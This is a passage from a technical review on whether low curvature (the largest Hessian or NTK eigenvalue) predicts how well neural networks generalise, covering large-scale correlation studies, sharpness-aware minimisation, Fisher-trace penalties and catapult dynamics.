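where dₗ is the width of layer l and rₗ₋₁ is a smoothed count of the directions that the activations entering that layer occupy. (This is a different effective rank from the trace divided by λ_max.) With three layers of width 1,000, inputs of the same dimension and 50,000 examples, the expression is about 1.1 if each count is 10, and 0.35 if each is 1.

The counts come from the eigenvalues of the learned features at each layer, not from Θ. Once an eigenvalue is large enough to count, further growth makes little difference. In Li and Xu's experiments, the counts fell during training, and the complexity measure behind the bound fell as networks got larger. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, most layers ended with an effective rank close to zero.

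The version of this bound that Li and Xu proved without extra conditions uses features on new data as well as on the training set. Computing it from the training set alone requires assuming that the directions the features occupy there match those in the wider population closely enough. They leave open whether natural properties of the features guarantee such a match, and suggest splitting the data as a possible workaround.

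## Does a smaller largest eigenvalue go with better test performance?

A smaller largest eigenvalue sometimes goes with better test performance. Among networks that are trained on small batches and differ only in step size, those with lower curvature usually do better on new data. The link weakens or reverses when other settings vary too. Methods that directly lower the curvature improve test accuracy only under some conditions.

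Few studies of this question measured λ_max itself. Most measured sharpness, sharpness adjusted for the size of the weights, or the trace of the Fisher matrix. In a classifier trained with cross-entropy, all three can fall while λ_max rises, so they are only indirect evidence about λ_max.

### Comparing thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They used every combination of three choices for each of seven settings: batch size, step size, depth, width, weight decay, optimiser and dropout (the share of units switched off at random during training). They stopped training when the cross-entropy reached about 0.01, because differences in training loss would otherwise predict much of the generalisation gap.

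They scored 40 measures by rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks that a measure ranks correctly by generalisation gap, minus the share it ranks wrongly. The most successful sharpness measure is the inverse of the largest change to the weights, relative to the size of each weight, that keeps the training error at or below 10% in the worst case. It scored 0.48, so it ranked about 74% of pairs correctly. A measure based on the product of the layers' largest stretching factors scored −0.54, although similar products bound λ_max in linear networks.

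The table shows the scores when only one setting varies. The last column gives the scores from ranking by the setting alone, for instance by predicting a smaller gap for the larger step size.

| Setting that varies | Sharpness | The setting itself |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Weight decay | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Batch size | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Depth | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Width | 0.27 | 0.17 |
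| Dropout | 0.15 | 0.97 |

For step size and weight decay, sharpness predicts the gap about as well as the setting itself does, so it may only reflect the setting. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues also tested how much sharpness adds once up to two of the settings are known. For the settings where it helped least, sharpness removed about 5% of the remaining uncertainty about which of two networks had the smaller gap. No other measure did better, but a copy of the true gap with random errors of 0.02 removed 16%.

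Averages like these can hide complete failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures derived from the same list and found that each had at least one set of training conditions in which it always predicted the wrong direction. Comparisons across datasets are even harder. In the linear networks of Singh and colleagues, a dataset dominated by one class leads to a larger λ_max, although such a dataset should be easier to learn.

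### Transformers and fine-tuned models

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* tested larger and more recent networks. Its main measure scales the change to each weight in proportion to that weight's size, so the rescaling objection of Dinh and colleagues does not apply.

In 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, and its rank correlation with sharpness was close to zero or negative. The next test used 72 versions of CLIP, a model first trained on a much larger dataset. Most of these versions were fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness did not predict their error on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the flatter models did worse on sketches and other unusual images, probably because larger steps during fine-tuning lower the sharpness but also damage the features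 that CLIP learned earlier.

Another 50 models were copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They differed only in their random seed, so sharpness could not reflect differences in step size. The correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04, even on a set of unusual sentences where the error ranged from 45% to 95%.

Results were more mixed for image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Among 200 ResNet-18 networks, sharpness correlated strongly with test error only among those trained with the same data augmentation (random alterations of the training images). Among 200 vision transformers, there was no strong positive correlation even among those with the same augmentation, and one version of the sharpness measure had an overall correlation of −0.68 with test error.

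A small model shows why no single measure can predict test performance on every task. In the model f(x) = Σ uᵢvᵢxᵢ, the weight on input coordinate i is βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. If the inputs are suitably whitened and uᵢ and vᵢ have the same size, the non-zero eigenvalues of Θ are 2|βᵢ|. A solution with β = (2, 0, 0, 0) has a λ_max of 4 and a trace of 4, while β = (1, 1, 1, 1) has a λ_max of 2 and a trace of 8. A small trace is the better sign when the target depends on only a few coordinates, and a small λ_max is the better sign when it depends on all of them about equally.

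Two recent studies give different answers. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) derives a formula that closely tracks the sharpness at critical points, where the gradient is zero, and finds that it is associated with test performance. But about 90% of the critical points had small values, so the association depends heavily on a few outliers. *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type* (2025) compared versions of a network saved during training and selected the one with the lowest sharpness. This gave 55.4% and 56.4% accuracy on new data in two comparisons, against 56.9% and 56.8% for the paper's own criterion.

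### Combining curvature with gradient noise

Curvature may predict generalisation better in combination with the variation in gradients between examples. Takeuchi's information criterion, a formula from classical statistics, estimates the generalisation gap as

trace(H⁻¹C)/n,

where H is the Hessian and C is the average, over examples, of each loss gradient multiplied by its own transpose. For squared loss near a good fit, H is close to JᵀJ/n, and C is the same average with each example weighted by its squared residual. If every squared residual equals s², then C = s²H, and every direction with non-zero curvature adds s² to the trace, however sharp it is. Doubling λ_max would then leave the estimate unchanged.

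The usual derivation of Takeuchi's information criterion assumes a single best set of parameters. Neural networks violate this assumption, since swapping two hidden units leaves the function the same. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) argues that the necessary conditions hold again in the lazy regime. The paper tests the criterion on more than 5,000 networks, covering 12 architectures and four datasets, and uses the number of parameters per training example as a rough measure of how close a network is to the lazy regime.

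The criterion generally correlated well with the gap when the network had many parameters per example, as in a VGG-16 with about 3,400 per image. The correlation was negative in a three-layer nonlinear network with 0.02 parameters per example and no skip connections, but it was strong in linear networks with the same ratio. Naganuma and colleagues did not measure how much Θ changed, so their evidence for the role of the lazy regime is indirect. In the larger networks, the traces of H, C and the Fisher matrix did not correlate with the gap on their own.

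In practice, the criterion had to be approximated for large networks, using only the diagonals of the matrices or the ratio of their traces. It was also estimated on validation data, and anyone with labelled validation data can measure the loss on new examples directly. If C were computed instead on training data that the network fits exactly, it would be zero and the formula would predict no gap.

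### Changing step size and batch size separately

All the results so far compare finished networks. Testing whether lower curvature causes better generalisation requires changing the curvature and measuring the test error. *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2022) did this in several ways, training each network until it classified 99% of its training images correctly. Most runs used VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation. The dropout runs used a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

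| Change | Sharpness | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Larger steps, batches of 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Larger steps, batches of 5,000 | Falls | Levels off |
| Larger steps and batches in the same ratio | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Stronger sharpness-aware minimisation, small batches | Falls | Rises |
| Stronger sharpness-aware minimisation, large batches | Falls | Does not improve, and can fall |
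| Very high dropout | Falls | Falls |
| Adding batch normalisation | Changes little | Falls at small steps, rises at large steps |

Only the first and fourth rows fit the idea that lower sharpness improves generalisation. The effect also doesn't begin below some threshold, because networks of similar sharpness did much better when trained on batches of 100 than on batches of 5,000.

In the third row, raising the step size from 0.005 to 0.025 and the batch size from 100 to 500 lowered the sharpness but left the test accuracy about the same. In this range, test accuracy depends on the ratio of step size to batch size, while sharpness also depends on the step size itself. The same ratio appears in Agarwala and Pennington's small-batch stability limit, which restricts the trace of Θ. The trace may therefore follow test accuracy more closely than λ_max does, but Kaur and colleagues did not measure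 the trace.

Some of these counterexamples are weaker in networks with batch normalisation, where larger steps and sharpness-aware minimisation improved test accuracy even with large batches. However, *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) had already found that regularised DenseNets, a type of convolutional network, tended to be sharper than unregularised ones on CIFAR-100 and yet generalised better.

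### What sharpness-aware minimisation does to Θ

Foret and colleagues designed sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to find flatter solutions. It takes a small step uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient at the original point:

w ← w − η∇L(w + ρ∇L(w)).

The number ρ sets the size of the uphill step. (Foret and colleagues also divide this step by the length of the gradient.) Under squared loss, the uphill step changes the residual from r to about (I + ρΘ/n)r. If J barely changes, the full update therefore multiplies the component of the residual along vᵢ by

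1 − ηs(1 + ρs), where s = λᵢ/n.

Training responds as if every eigenvalue were larger by the factor 1 + ρs, which is greatest for λ_max. The limit on the step size becomes

η(s + ρs²) < 2, with s = λ_max/n.

Agarwala and Dauphin (2023) proved in *SAM operates far from home* that this condition governs convergence near an exact fit. They then measured λ_max in a fully connected network trained to separate two CIFAR-10 classes, with η = 0.004 and ρ = 0.01. In their normalisation, which leaves out 1/n, the limit on λ_max is 500 for gradient descent and about 179 for SAM. In both cases λ_max levelled off close to the limit.

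SAM does not always lower λ_max. In random quadratic models trained with small steps, λ_max ended at least as high under SAM as under gradient descent. At the start of training, SAM shrinks each singular value of J in proportion to the squared component of the residual along the matching eigenvector. The component along the top eigenvector disappears first, so SAM's effect on λ_max soon weakens. With larger steps, SAM does keep λ_max lower, because its stability limit is lower than gradient descent's.

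The same model suggests why SAM may help more with small batches. In the first step, full-batch SAM on average shrinks J along the current residual. With small batches, SAM mostly shrinks each example's gradient in proportion to that example's squared residual. This directly reduces the contribution of badly fitted examples to the trace, whether or not the residual lies along the top eigenvector. The proof covers only the first step in a random model.

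On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet trained with squared loss reached a test error of 4.4% with SAM and 5.3% with SGD. Agarwala and Dauphin also tried using SAM for only part of training. Both early and late use improved on SGD, though late use generally worked better. Since early use helped, the gain does not come only from where training ends up.

### Penalising the Fisher trace

In *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2021) first trained residual networks on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with different step sizes. The trace of the Fisher matrix after two to seven epochs was a good predictor of final test accuracy, and runs with a larger early trace did worse. Varying the batch size on the CIFAR datasets gave similar results.

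To test whether the trace matters in itself, they kept the step size fixed and added a penalty to the loss. To compute the penalty, they drew labels from the network's own predictions, averaged the resulting gradients over a batch, and took the squared length of that average. Because the labels are independent and each gradient averages to zero, the products of different examples' gradients cancel on average, leaving the Fisher trace divided by the batch size. The penalty therefore targets the trace rather than the largest eigenvalue.

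The table compares test accuracy at the best step size with test accuracy at one 10 to 30 times smaller:

| Network and data | Best step size | Small step size | Small step size with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, TinyImageNet | 54.7% | 52.6% | 56.7% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 45.9% | 36.9% | 49.9% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 76.9% | 71.3% | 79.7% |

The penalty more than made up for the small step size in these networks. Adding it to training with the best step size and data augmentation improved accuracy in four of five cases, by 0.4 to 5.3 percentage points. The step size was the same with and without the penalty, so these gains cannot come from the step size alone.

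The penalty on gradient length had to start early in training to close the gap. Its effect was largest when some labels were wrong. With half the CIFAR-100 training labels random, it raised VGG-11's test accuracy from 30.1% to 51.3%. The mislabelled examples had longer gradients, so the penalty affected them more, and the network learned them more slowly relative to the correctly labelled ones.

Slower memorisation could therefore explain the improvement without any direct benefit from a flatter loss. A penalty that used uniformly random labels gave similar results, and penalising the gradient with respect to the input did slightly better on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. The experiments are good evidence that limiting gradients early in training can improve generalisation, but they do not show that lowering λ_max would have the same effect.

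### Catapults and better features

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Catapults in SGD*, measured λ_max directly while training several architectures with squared loss, including a Wide ResNet and a vision transformer. They found that λ_max dropped at each spike in the training loss. In three smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10, the step size exceeded the stability limit for the current batch at 95–97% of the steps where the loss rose. The spikes are therefore repeated catapults, the bursts of instability that Lewkowycz and colleagues had described at the start of training.

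Zhu and colleagues triggered several catapults in full-batch gradient descent by repeatedly raising the step size. Test error fell as the number of catapults grew. They attribute this to better features. To measure the features, they took the gradient of the output with respect to the input, multiplied it by its own transpose, and averaged over inputs. The resulting matrix shows which changes in the input affect the output most. They compared it with the same matrix for the true function, on a scale where 1 means the two are proportional.

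Smaller batches also produced more catapults, because λ_max varies more between small batches and exceeds the limit more often. On one synthetic task the results were:

| Batch size | Test loss | Feature alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 2,000 (full batch) | 0.74 | 0.81 |

With the step size cut to a twentieth, batch size had little effect on test performance. The improvement appeared only when the steps were large enough to cause catapults, so batch size alone does not explain it.

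Lower λ_max does not explain the better test performance either. When a target depends on every direction in the input, there are no special directions for the network to learn. On such targets, catapults lowered λ_max, as they do by definition, but improved neither alignment nor test performance. This fits the finding of Jiang, Cohen and Li that larger steps turn the leading eigenvectors of Θ towards the targets.

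Better alignment is thus a more plausible reason for the gains than a smaller λ_max, though the evidence for it is still mostly correlational. The true function is unknown for real images, so Zhu and colleagues substituted a highly accurate network. We should therefore expect some correlation between alignment and test accuracy, because a network that resembles an accurate one is likely to be accurate too. Zhu and colleagues also did not vary the alignment while holding λ_max, step size and batch size fixed.
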